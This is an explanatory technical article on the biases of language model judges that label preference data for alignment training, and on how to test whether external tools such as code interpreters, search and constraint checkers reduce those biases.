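# Using external tools to reduce bias in language model judges that score alignment data

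## Language model judges, their biases and what a tool can add

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or picks the best of several answers. Developers began using LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly for open-ended replies. The judges' verdicts determine leaderboard rankings and are also used in alignment, the part of training that shapes a model towards the behaviour its developers want. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists rewards for reinforcement learning and the filtering of synthetic training data among the uses of these verdicts.

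Some of a language model judge's mistakes come from bias, a systematic pull on its verdicts from a feature that should not count, such as length or formatting. One proposed remedy is an external tool, meaning anything outside the judge's own text generation that returns evidence about an answer, such as a code interpreter, a search engine, a checking program or a separately trained classifier. Writers on the subject often merge the claim that a tool makes the judge more accurate with the claim that it makes the judge less biased. Researchers usually measure accuracy as agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that a reference label marks as better (guessing gives 50%). A judge can become more accurate without becoming less biased.

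### From a verdict to training data

The process starts with a prompt, such as a request for a function that merges overlapping time intervals. A model samples two or more answers, and the judge scores them or chooses between them. The result goes into a dataset as a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, name the two usual ways of training on such pairs.

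In reinforcement learning from feedback, developers first fit a reward model, which gives an answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The standard form ties the rewards to the labels through the logistic function σ:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Reinforcement learning then trains the model towards answers with a high r. The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It keeps the same formula but replaces r with a scaled log-ratio of the answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen copy from before training. Each step raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In both methods, the label is the only information about the judge's decision that reaches the model, so the update is the same whether the judge picked the first answer for its correct code or for its tidy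 headings.

Language model judges work in three formats. *FairJudge* (2026) writes the pointwise format as Judge(x) → y, where y is the score for one answer, and the pairwise format as Judge(x₁, x₂) → y, where y is a preference between two answers. In the listwise format, the judge ranks a whole set at once. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had judges rank eight medical answers at a time, and each ranking contains 28 preference pairs. The formats give different information. In that study, the model whose answers ranked last still received about 66% of the available points, so the scores separated the answers much less clearly than the rankings did.

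### Five biases, and how far judges differ

Position bias is a verdict that depends on the order of the answers, as when a judge picks whichever answer comes first, even after the two are swapped. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of content, as when a two-line tip for cleaning a showerhead loses to the same tip spread over three paragraphs. Style bias is a preference for rich formatting or polished wording regardless of correctness. Self-preference is a judge's preference for text written by itself or by similar models. The fifth bias is crediting unsupported citations, as when an answer that ends with "Source: WHO guidelines" beats the identical answer without that line, though nobody has checked the guidelines.

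Position bias is the best known of these biases, and it has nearly disappeared from current general-purpose models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found it in none of the 2026 LLM judges it tested, but did find it in eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a label with probabilities and writes no text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these models, JEV, on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with an objectively correct answer. JEV was 6.4 points more accurate when the better answer came second, while the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 varied by less than a point. JEV costs about 4 cents per thousand judgments and GPT-6 about 12 dollars, so anyone labelling millions of pairs has a reason to use JEV despite its position bias.

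Style bias is larger. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and measured bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. The result was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are a small sample, but the wide gap suggests that the judges' preference isn't only because markdown may be easier to read.

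Even the direction of verbosity bias varies between judges. Soumik also had judges compare answers with padded versions that added no facts. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the padded versions (+0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the originals (−0.12). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports a verbosity bias in all five of its 2026 LLM judges. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an effect below 0.011 for each of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversational questions. These studies use different answer pairs and scales, so their numbers cannot be compared directly, and a developer would do better to measure the bias of the judge actually in use than to rely on a published figure.

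*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested how citations affect judges by adding source labels and evidence blocks to answers without changing their substance. The judges could call a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with these additions 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Added length did not explain the effect, and source labels alone were among the strongest triggers. Judges do react to corrupted citations, but in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), randomly wrong publication years reduced support for an answer more than future years did, which is odd if the judges were checking whether the citation could be genuine.

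Self-preference is the most carefully measured of these biases, but the measurements disagree. Ansari and colleagues had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers with the names hidden. For each answer, they took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores can show the opposite. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places better than the other models did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A judge that scores every answer harshly also gives its own answers low scores, so the raw scores hide its preference.

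*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of about equal quality. It measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often the model chose a given answer in both orders when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored +0.307, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, a bias against its own answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three scored near zero. The paper treated answers as equal in quality when two other language models gave them nearly equal scores. Those two models agreed only moderately with each other (a rank correlation of 0.66), so the individual figures deserve some caution, but the spread between models is too wide to be explained by this disagreement.

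### Three causes of a wrong verdict

A judge may err because it lacks a fact or cannot carry out a computation. It may also have everything it needs and still give weight to an irrelevant feature, or it may err at random.

Random error is the least worrying kind. Between two rounds of data collection by Li and colleagues, JEV changed seven of its 350 JudgeBench verdicts, but the number it got right changed by only one because the changes nearly cancelled out.

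Missing evidence does more damage. You and colleagues divide it into the state of something outside the text, such as whether a patch runs, and facts the judge doesn't know, such as a current drug dosage. Li and colleagues similarly separate verdicts that a judge can read off the text from verdicts that it must derive. JEV stayed within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, refusals and factual questions with the evidence supplied, but trailed by 12.9 points on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. A stronger model helps but does not remove the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the expensive judge solved a task about time intervals in only one of three tries and praised a bug that its own solutions contained. The cheaper judge solved the task every time and did not praise the bug. When the text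 gave nothing to check against, Li and colleagues found that JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were all close to guessing, at 53.5% to 56.0% agreement, with an average confidence above 0.9.

A judge that lacks evidence must still answer, which can lead to bias. Findeis and colleagues argue that an annotator who cannot follow a program's syntax may judge it by its style, and that one who faces dozens of factual statements may judge them by the quality of the writing. Results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents answers in several styles, fit this account. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. JEV's deficit on such pairs was 9.1 points for chat but 21.8 for code and 23.4 for mathematics, where it is least able to work out the answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two judges differ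 in more than their ability to compute. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that self-preference on medical and coding tasks grew with the length of the answer, as one would expect if longer answers are harder to check.

A toy calculation shows how a tool can reduce the effect of a judge's formatting bias without changing the bias itself. Suppose a judge can establish which answer is correct on a share k of pairs, and on the rest picks the better-formatted answer with probability s. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)s when the correct answer is better formatted and k + (1 − k)(1 − s) when the wrong one is. With k = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the accuracies are 92% and 68%, a gap of 24 points. A tool that raises k to 0.9 shrinks the gap to 6 points, even though s stays at 0.8. When both answers are correct, the judge picks the better-formatted one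 80% of the time with or without the tool.

Conversely, inability can look like bias. A judge that fails a question and then prefers its own wrong answer to a right one seems to favour itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked again. Most of the apparent favouritism remained, although neither answer was now the judge's own. Over 37,448 pairs, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured. Some self-preference did survive the correction. On a mathematics set, Qwen2.5-72B had preferred its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%, and 20 percentage points of that remained. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) guards against the same mistake by measuring bias only on verdicts that the judge first got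 right. The ranking measure of Ansari and colleagues cancels out the quality of the answer, but it does not rule out that a model and its own judge share a misconception.

Consistent errors in a judge's labels matter more for training than random errors, which tend to cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains why for human raters, and the same mechanism applies to LLM judges. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of random label noise, but a reward model learns a consistent bias as if it were part of what people want. If a bias raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.53 when two answers are equally good, then by the formula above, a reward model that fits those labels gives the longer answer an extra reward of ln(0.53/0.47), about 0.12. More labels from the same judge make the estimate of 0.53 more precise but don't remove the bias. Reinforcement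 learning with this reward model then favors longer answers.

### What each kind of tool could address

Code execution and search are the most common tools in the systems that You et al. surveyed. In principle, the main kinds of tool address different causes of error.

| External tool | Evidence it returns | Errors it could correct | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Test results, a recomputed figure | The judge cannot trace the code or do the sum | Readability, elegance |
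| Search engine | Passages for or against a claim | The judge lacks the fact, or credits a source that does not support the claim | The choice between two true answers |
| Checking program | Pass or fail on a hard constraint, an exactly checkable instruction such as a word limit | Miscounting, including random slips | Everything the program does not test |
| Specialised classifier | A score for one property, such as harmfulness | Weak skill on that property; attention to style, if its training data balanced style | Biases in its own training labels |

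Most of the table concerns missing evidence. A fact-checking tool has no direct effect on position bias, because a search for the year a bridge opened returns the same passages whichever answer the judge sees first. The bias arises later, when the judge reads both answers and chooses. Good evidence can make the choice so clear that position no longer matters, an effect represented by k in the calculation above. When both answers pass the check, the evidence favors neither, and position bias decides the choice. Asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, addresses this bias more directly and needs no tool.

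Web search also cannot settle matters of taste, such as whether a letter of condolence should run to three lines or ten, because no source contains the right answer. Findeis and colleagues note that an annotator who judges only by correctness may miss the readability that separates a correct answer from an excellent one.

Tools can partly address self-preference. Running the code exposes a bug caused by a misconception that the judge and the author share, but it doesn't change a judge's preference for a certain writing style. Style probably matters, since Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the authors' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places, which suggests that the judges respond to something in the text.

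A tool also has to test the property being judged. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions to science problems that reach the right result by a shortcut that skips the analysis the problem was meant to test. Its judges missed shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability, and the paper concludes that judges will need tools and web access to close this gap. But a step-by-step checker detected shortcuts poorly. It flagged 53.0% of the honest solutions for small slips and passed 14.7% of the shortcuts, since a shortcut can be free of errors at every step.

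Finally, the same judge usually interprets the evidence that a tool returns. In the fact-checking tool of Findeis and colleagues, a language model splits the answer into claims and decides whether the search results support them. If the model misreads a passage or checks the wrong claim, its error can be mistaken for outside evidence.

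## Measuring bias before and after adding a tool

To find out whether a tool reduces a judge's bias, a tester needs pairs of answers in which quality cannot explain the verdict. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of equally good answers.
2. Change one irrelevant feature of one answer in each pair, for instance by padding it or adding markdown.
3. Have the judge compare each pair before and after the change, in both presentation orders.
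4. Repeat step 3 with the tool switched on.

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) used a similar design and reported two numbers. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when only the irrelevant feature changes. The biased-answer win rate is the share of quality-matched pairs in which the answer with the feature wins.

The share of verdicts an edit changes can differ widely from the edited answer's win rate. When Huang and colleagues added headers, bullet points and emojis to an answer, the model OLMo-2 13B changed only 1.83% of its verdicts, yet the edited answer won 89.58% of the time. The likely reason is position bias. The same model changed its preference on 93.52% of pairs when the order was reversed, so it was mostly choosing by position, and an answer in the favoured position wins with or without emojis. Step 3 therefore uses both orders, and the win rate after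 the edit needs to be compared with the same answer's win rate before it.

### Building the pairs

Matching quality is difficult. For the verbosity test described earlier, Soumik had a language model expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. An early version of the analysis overstated the bias because it used an answer's slot instead of its actual length. Counting the words in the finished answers avoids this error.

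A remedy may also overcorrect and teach the judge to distrust length altogether. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which the longer answer is better, because the shorter one is the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges in the study chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) includes a similar check: one of its nine alterations damages the better answer, so the judge should switch to the other one.

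Some verdicts change when the judge sees the same pair again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate over repeated trials was 0% on some knowledge questions and 46% on one coding question. A flip rate of 20% after adding markdown is little evidence that markdown affects the verdicts if repeating the unaltered pairs gives 18%, so the tester should run those pairs twice and report that flip rate too.

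Random flips can also make the biased-answer win rate misleading. A judge that chooses at random has a win rate of 50%, as an unbiased judge would, so a tool that only adds noise will push the rate towards 50% and seem to have removed the bias. The randomness shows up in the flip rate and in the judge's agreement on ordinary pairs, where one answer is better.

Ties can mislead in the same way, because a tool that turns many preferences into ties lowers the biased answer's win rate without helping the judge choose. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge with its own verdict on the clean text and sorts the changed verdicts by whether they moved from neutral to a side, from a side to neutral, or from one side to the other. Sorting them this way shows how many preferences became ties.

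Where matched pairs are hard to make, *BiasScope* (2026) instead takes pairs with a known better answer, rewrites the worse answer to add the suspect feature, and checks whether the judge's error rate rises. Either way, each bias needs its own test. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sensitivity to 12 biases averaged 10.2% but ranged from 1.7% to 22.1%.

### Why agreement cannot show that bias fell

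Removing a judge's bias can lower its agreement with a benchmark's labels. If the longer answer is also the better one in 70% of the pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with the labels 70% of the time. If the judge loses its preference for length and has no other basis for choosing, its agreement drops to 50%.

A judge's agreement with human labels can improve without a measured fall in its bias. One remedy that Soumik tested combines order swapping, a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. On MT-Bench, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels from 63.5% to 71.0%, but the model's verbosity bias (the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter) also rose, from +0.24 to +0.36. Llama 3.3-70B gained 4.5 points of agreement while its verbosity bias rose from +0.44 to +0.56. With 50 length pairs, a rise of 0.12 could come from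 as few as three changed verdicts, so I wouldn't conclude that the remedy makes verbosity bias worse. But the results show no sign of a fall, which the agreement figures alone would have suggested.

Agreement also includes matches that would occur by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Neither agreement with human labels nor consistency can substitute for a bias test. *Reliability without Validity* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench 84.9% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement (κ) was only 0.51. In the same study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the same biased verdicts, with test-retest reliability above 0.95 and first-slot win rates 19.2 and 12.5 points away from 50%, respectively.

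### How RM-Bench crosses correctness with style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the style of answers so that its effect can be measured. Each of the 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. The benchmark pairs every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

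| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed, with markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on the cells where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The gap between them is the accuracy the judge loses when style favours the wrong answer, so it measures style bias.

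In the 2024 results, two reward models had almost the same overall average but appeared to have different biases. BTRM Qwen2 7B averaged 64.9%, scoring 90.7% on easy comparisons, 69.7% on normal and 34.5% on hard, so it strongly favoured elaborate answers. SOLAR 10.7B averaged 64.8%, scoring 57.5% on easy, 67.6% on normal and 69.4% on hard, which points to a mild preference for short answers. Both models are old now, but the test design is still useful.

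A tester can run RM-Bench with and without a tool and see whether the gap narrows. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) added verification steps to a reward model and cut its gap on the chat questions from 42.1 points to 25.8. But the gap can narrow even if the judge is still as biased toward markdown, because the tool may only have helped it decide more pairs on substance, as in the earlier toy calculation. A tester can use quality-matched pairs to check whether the bias itself has fallen.

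The style matching is also imperfect. In the chat questions, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (word fragments) and the detailed right ones 351, so the wrong answer has a small length advantage even in some "normal" comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that RM-Bench scores predict the results of training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained on them, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the reward models' RM-Bench scores and the language models' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation for RewardBench, an older benchmark, was 0.21. With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

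### A paired test, with invented numbers

Suppose a tester has 200 pairs of answers matched for quality, with one answer in each pair longer than the other. The judge picks the longer answer in 130 pairs without the tool and in 116 with it. These numbers are invented.

| | Longer wins with tool | Shorter wins with tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Longer wins without tool** | 108 | 22 | 130 |
| **Shorter wins without tool** | 8 | 62 | 70 |
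| **Total** | 116 | 84 | 200 |

If the 65% and 58% came from two separate samples of 200 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 points. The 7-point fall would then give z = 1.4. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time, so the result would be inconclusive.

But the samples aren't separate. The same 200 pairs went through both conditions, and on 170 of them the verdict stayed the same. Those pairs carry no information about whether the tool shifted the judge. McNemar's test looks only at the 30 that changed, 22 away from the longer answer and 8 towards it. If the tool had no effect on the bias, moves in either direction would be equally likely, and the split should be close to 15 and 15. The test statistic is

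z = (22 − 8) / √(22 + 8) ≈ 2.6

A split this uneven would occur by chance between 1% and 2% of the time, depending on whether the tester uses this approximation or the exact calculation. The estimated fall is still 7 points, but its 95% interval now runs from about 2 to 12 points.

The longer answer still wins 58% of the pairs, which is more than two standard errors above 50%. The tool reduced the bias, but a good part of it remains. The test assumes the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs came from 50 prompts, with four versions of each, the tester should treat the prompt as the unit of analysis, or the result will look more certain than it is.

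In Soumik's study, the combined remedy clearly improved agreement: it corrected 69 of Claude Sonnet 4's 400 MT-Bench verdicts and made 23 correct ones wrong. Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to reliably detect a change of about 4 to 5 points. Many claimed effects of tools are smaller than that, and a study of 100 pairs has little chance of confirming them.

### What to hold constant

The judge model must be the same before and after adding the tool, because stronger models are often less biased even without one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, but only 11.7% to 14.7% for the larger MiniMax models. Across eight judges, accuracy and the position flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. A developer who adds web search and upgrades the judge at the same time would probably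 see bias fall even if the search had no effect.

The judge's prompt can change how much a tool appears to help. Findeis and colleagues tested GPT-4o on pairs of long factual answers, after planting one to three errors in one answer of each pair. Without tools, a short prompt that asked only for the better text gave 63% agreement. A longer prompt, which among other things asked the same model to write its own answer first, gave 78%. Adding tools raised agreement to 81% in the first set-up and 80% in the second, gains of 18 and 2 points. The dataset has 100 prompts, so 2 points is about two pairs. A paper that reported only the short-prompt comparison would have credited the tools with an 18-point gain, most of which better instructions can achieve without them.

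Most tool-using judges also come with extra instructions for choosing tools and reading their output. Findeis and colleagues left these out, giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search with its ordinary judging prompts, and saw no notable improvement on any of four datasets. With the longer prompt, the model often ignored the required output format, which made many verdicts unusable. The tools evidently needed the extra instructions, which might also improve judging on their own. One way to test this is to run the whole pipeline with the tool's results blanked out.

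Compute is the third thing to match. A tool-using judge may call the model five or ten times per pair, so a fair baseline should get a similar amount of compute. The simplest option is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict, though self-critique is a stronger baseline. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting is not a general fix, because the votes tend to share the same errors.

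### Remedies that use no tool

A tool is worth its cost only if it works better than cheaper remedies. In 2025, Soumik compared several of these remedies on five judges, all models that are now old. The tests used 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Each cell gives percent agreement on MT-Bench, then on LLMBar.

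| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swapping | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

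Order swapping means asking the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recording a tie if the two verdicts disagree. It raised agreement with the labels slightly on MT-Bench and lowered it for every judge on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of this difference comes from how ties are scored. Human raters called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, so some of the new ties matched the labels. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error.

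The LLMBar result is less damaging for training data than it looks, because a developer can leave tied pairs out of the dataset. This makes the dataset smaller but doesn't add wrong labels. Its quality then depends on how accurate the remaining labels are, which the agreement figures in the table don't measure.

Step-by-step reasoning never lowered agreement on either set, and it needs only one call. It also reduced style bias in the two larger judges that had the most, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No remedy reduced verbosity bias in all the judges. GPT-4o had almost none with the plain prompt (−0.04) but +0.26 with step-by-step reasoning.

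*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an external tool with two remedies that need no second model. The tool, RBD-8B, is a separate model trained to detect bias in a judge's verdict and explain it, after which the judge decides again. The two remedies were a prompt that warns the judge about the bias and a self-critique, in which the judge checks its own verdict for bias and reconsiders. Across 21 combinations of three judges and seven biases, self-critique beat the plain prompt in 20 and the external detector in 20.

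The detector made all three judges less consistent when the responses switched order, even though position bias was one of the four biases it was trained on. For Gemma 4 26B, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the swap fell from 83.7% to 60.4% with the detector, while self-critique raised it to 87.8%.

The warning worked best against fabricated citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time with the plain prompt, 81.2% with the detector, 84.4% with self-critique and 90.6% with the warning. During self-critique, the model typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled its verdict unbiased.

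In the citation pairs, Yin and colleagues always gave the fabricated citations to the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%, so the test cannot distinguish a fair judge from one that has overcorrected. Pairs in which the right answer has the citation would distinguish the two, just as the truncated answers do for length. Even so, the result sets a standard for anyone proposing a tool: the baseline should include a one-sentence warning, since adding one takes almost no effort.

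### Saturated benchmarks and wrong labels

A benchmark cannot show that a tool helps if the judge already gets nearly everything right. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored above 97% on the RewardBench coding subsets. Each subset has 164 pairs, so a tool could correct at most five errors, and they built harder sets for this reason. Harder benchmarks can saturate too. *Reliability without Validity* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, which leaves about 13 errors.

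MT-Bench also separates judges poorly. The 21 judges in that study fell within 13.5 points of κ on MT-Bench but were spread over 60.4 points on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3-70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A tool could make a judge much better at hard questions while barely changing its MT-Bench score.

Wrong reference labels do more harm as judges improve. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a perfect judge scores only 1 − e, and the measured gain in accuracy is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. This loss is minor at 2% wrong labels, but the errors are rarely random. Findeis and colleagues made a hard mathematics set from the 116 problems that GPT-4o was marked as failing, and in two of them its answer was correct and the reference was wrong. Selecting the problems that a good model gets wrong also selects problems with wrong labels. The judges with tools consistently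 preferred the two correct answers and lost points for it, while the judges without tools preferred them only some of the time.

The same could happen with their factual pairs. The researchers planted errors in one answer and corrected only the obvious mistakes that they noticed in the other. If a search tool found a real mistake they had missed, the finding would count as a failure of the tool.

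Reference labels can be biased as well as wrong. GPT-4 supplied the labels for two of the five datasets that Huang and colleagues used to measure accuracy, which gives an advantage to judges whose preferences resemble GPT-4's. RewardBench stores the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets a perfect score unless the tester shuffles the order.

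## Deciding when to call a tool and how much weight to give its result

A tool affects a verdict only if it runs on the pair and its result carries some weight in the decision. To weigh the results, one system from 2025 has a language model read the tools' reports and decide, while another adds up scores. Both use models that are now old, but You and colleagues find the same two approaches in more recent judges.

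### The Evaluation Agent

Findeis and colleagues built the Evaluation Agent around an ordinary LLM judge, which still decides the pairs that no tool suits. The system handles a pair in four steps:

1. A language model reads each answer separately, together with the prompt, and fills in a short form about it. For the code tool, the form asks only whether running code might help. For the fact-checking tool it has five items, including whether the text resembles a wiki page and how likely a web search is to help, on a scale from 0 to 5.
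2. Each tool that the form marks as useful runs once on that answer. The tools are a fact checker that searches the web, a code interpreter and a separate checker for arithmetic.
3. A final call receives the prompt, both answers and all the reports. It writes a short justification and names the better answer.
4. If the form marks no tool as useful, the system skips steps 2 and 3, and the ordinary judge decides.

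One pair in the data concerns the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The worse answer gives the number of storeys as nine, and the better one gives it as eight. Both read like encyclopedia entries, so the form should send both to the fact checker, which splits each answer into claims and marks each claim with a tick or a cross. If the checker works, the final call receives the nine-storey claim marked with a cross.

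When the form marks a tool as useful for only one of the two answers, the system chooses between the tool route and the ordinary judge at random, with equal odds. The same pair can therefore take different routes on different runs.

In this design, the model fills in fixed fields instead of writing free text, and it cannot call a second tool after reading the first report. Findeis and colleagues had tried prototypes that gave the model more freedom, but they were much less reliable.

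### RewardAgent

RewardAgent, by Peng and colleagues, starts from a conventional reward model, ArmoRM, and adds the results of checks to its score. It has three parts. A router, the step that decides which tools to run, gives a language model the prompt and a short description of each available check, and the model names the checks that the prompt needs. Verification agents then run those checks. One compares the factual claims in the two answers, and the other writes and runs small programs that test hard constraints such as a word limit. The last part computes a weighted sum:

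r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y), summed over the checks i in A_x

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_RM(x, y) is the reward model's score, and λ is the weight of that score. A_x is the set of checks that the router chose for the prompt, a_i(x, y) is the score from check i, and w_i is the weight of that check. The answer with the higher total wins. Peng and colleagues set λ and every w_i to 1.0 and left prompt-dependent weights to future work.

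RewardAgent's router uses only the prompt to choose checks, so both answers always go through the same ones. The Evaluation Agent chooses tools using a form that describes the answer itself. An answer padded with extra facts might therefore trigger a search when a shorter one does not, and the padding, which should not count, would affect how the system judges the pair. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Using only the prompt also has a drawback, because the router must predict whether the answers will contain anything worth checking.

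### Why the scales matter as much as the weights

Equal weights in the formula need not balance preference and correctness evenly. In an invented example, a user asks for a product description that stays under 100 words and mentions the warranty. The first answer is polished and mentions the warranty, but runs to 130 words. The second is plainer and meets both constraints. The reward model gives them preference scores of 0.16 and 0.12. The constraint check scores each answer by the share of constraints it meets, which gives 0.5 and 1.0.

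With all weights at 1, the totals are 0.66 and 1.12, and the second answer wins. For the first answer to win, λ would have to satisfy

0.16λ + 0.5 > 0.12λ + 1.0

which gives 0.04λ > 0.5, or λ > 12.5. The preference score would need more than twelve times the weight of the check to change this verdict, because the preference scores differ by 0.04 and the check scores by 0.5.

Now suppose the developer switches to a reward model that ranks answers the same way but gives scores a hundred times larger. The totals become 16.5 and 13.0, so the first answer wins, even though the answers, the check and the stated weights haven't changed.

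The scales also determine how much the reward model's bias affects the total score. If markdown adds b to the preference score, it adds λb to the total, regardless of the check results. The difference in check scores can outweigh λb when only one answer passes the checks. If both pass, their check scores cancel, and the answer with markdown wins when the two are otherwise equal.

One remedy is to divide each kind of score by its standard deviation over a sample of answers before adding them. If the preference scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the check scores 0.25, the first answer leads by two standard deviations on preference and trails by two on the check, so equal weights now give a tie. A developer can also correct for the scales by fitting λ and the w_i to labelled pairs, using the logistic formula that reward models use. But if long answers tend to get better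 labels, the fitted λ will tend to preserve the reward model's preference for length.

The range of each score matters as much as its weight. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives both for a reward used to train a small model that writes software tools. In one configuration, the reward was the sum of a format score from 0 to 1, the share of test questions that the new tool answered correctly, and 0.5 times an LLM judge's score for code quality. The judge's score ran from −0.5 to 1, so its weighted range was 0.75, three-quarters of the test score's range, even though its weight was only half as large. A score's influence also depends on how much it varies. If nearly every tool has a perfect format score, that score hardly affects the ranking.

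Peng and colleagues are less clear about score ranges. They say the factuality score ranges from 0 to 1, but they prompt the model for a score from 1 to 10. If they added the 1-to-10 score to the sum without rescaling it, one point of factuality would count as much as the difference between meeting every constraint and meeting none.

Averaging over constraints adds another hidden weight. An answer loses 0.5 for breaking one of two constraints but 0.2 for breaking one of five. The same advantage in style might therefore make up for a missed word limit in a prompt with many constraints but not in a prompt with few.

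### Adding scores, applying a veto or reading the report

A third way to use a tool's result is as a veto, rejecting any answer that fails a check and letting the ordinary judge choose among the rest.

| Rule | What sets the tool's influence | If the tool wrongly fails a good answer | Where the judge's own bias can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The weights and the score ranges | The answer loses points but may still win | On every pair, in proportion to λ |
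| Veto | The pass mark | The answer loses, unless its rival fails too | On pairs where both answers pass or both fail |
| A model reads the report | The model, its prompt and the wording of the report | The model may notice the mistake | On every pair, including through position bias |

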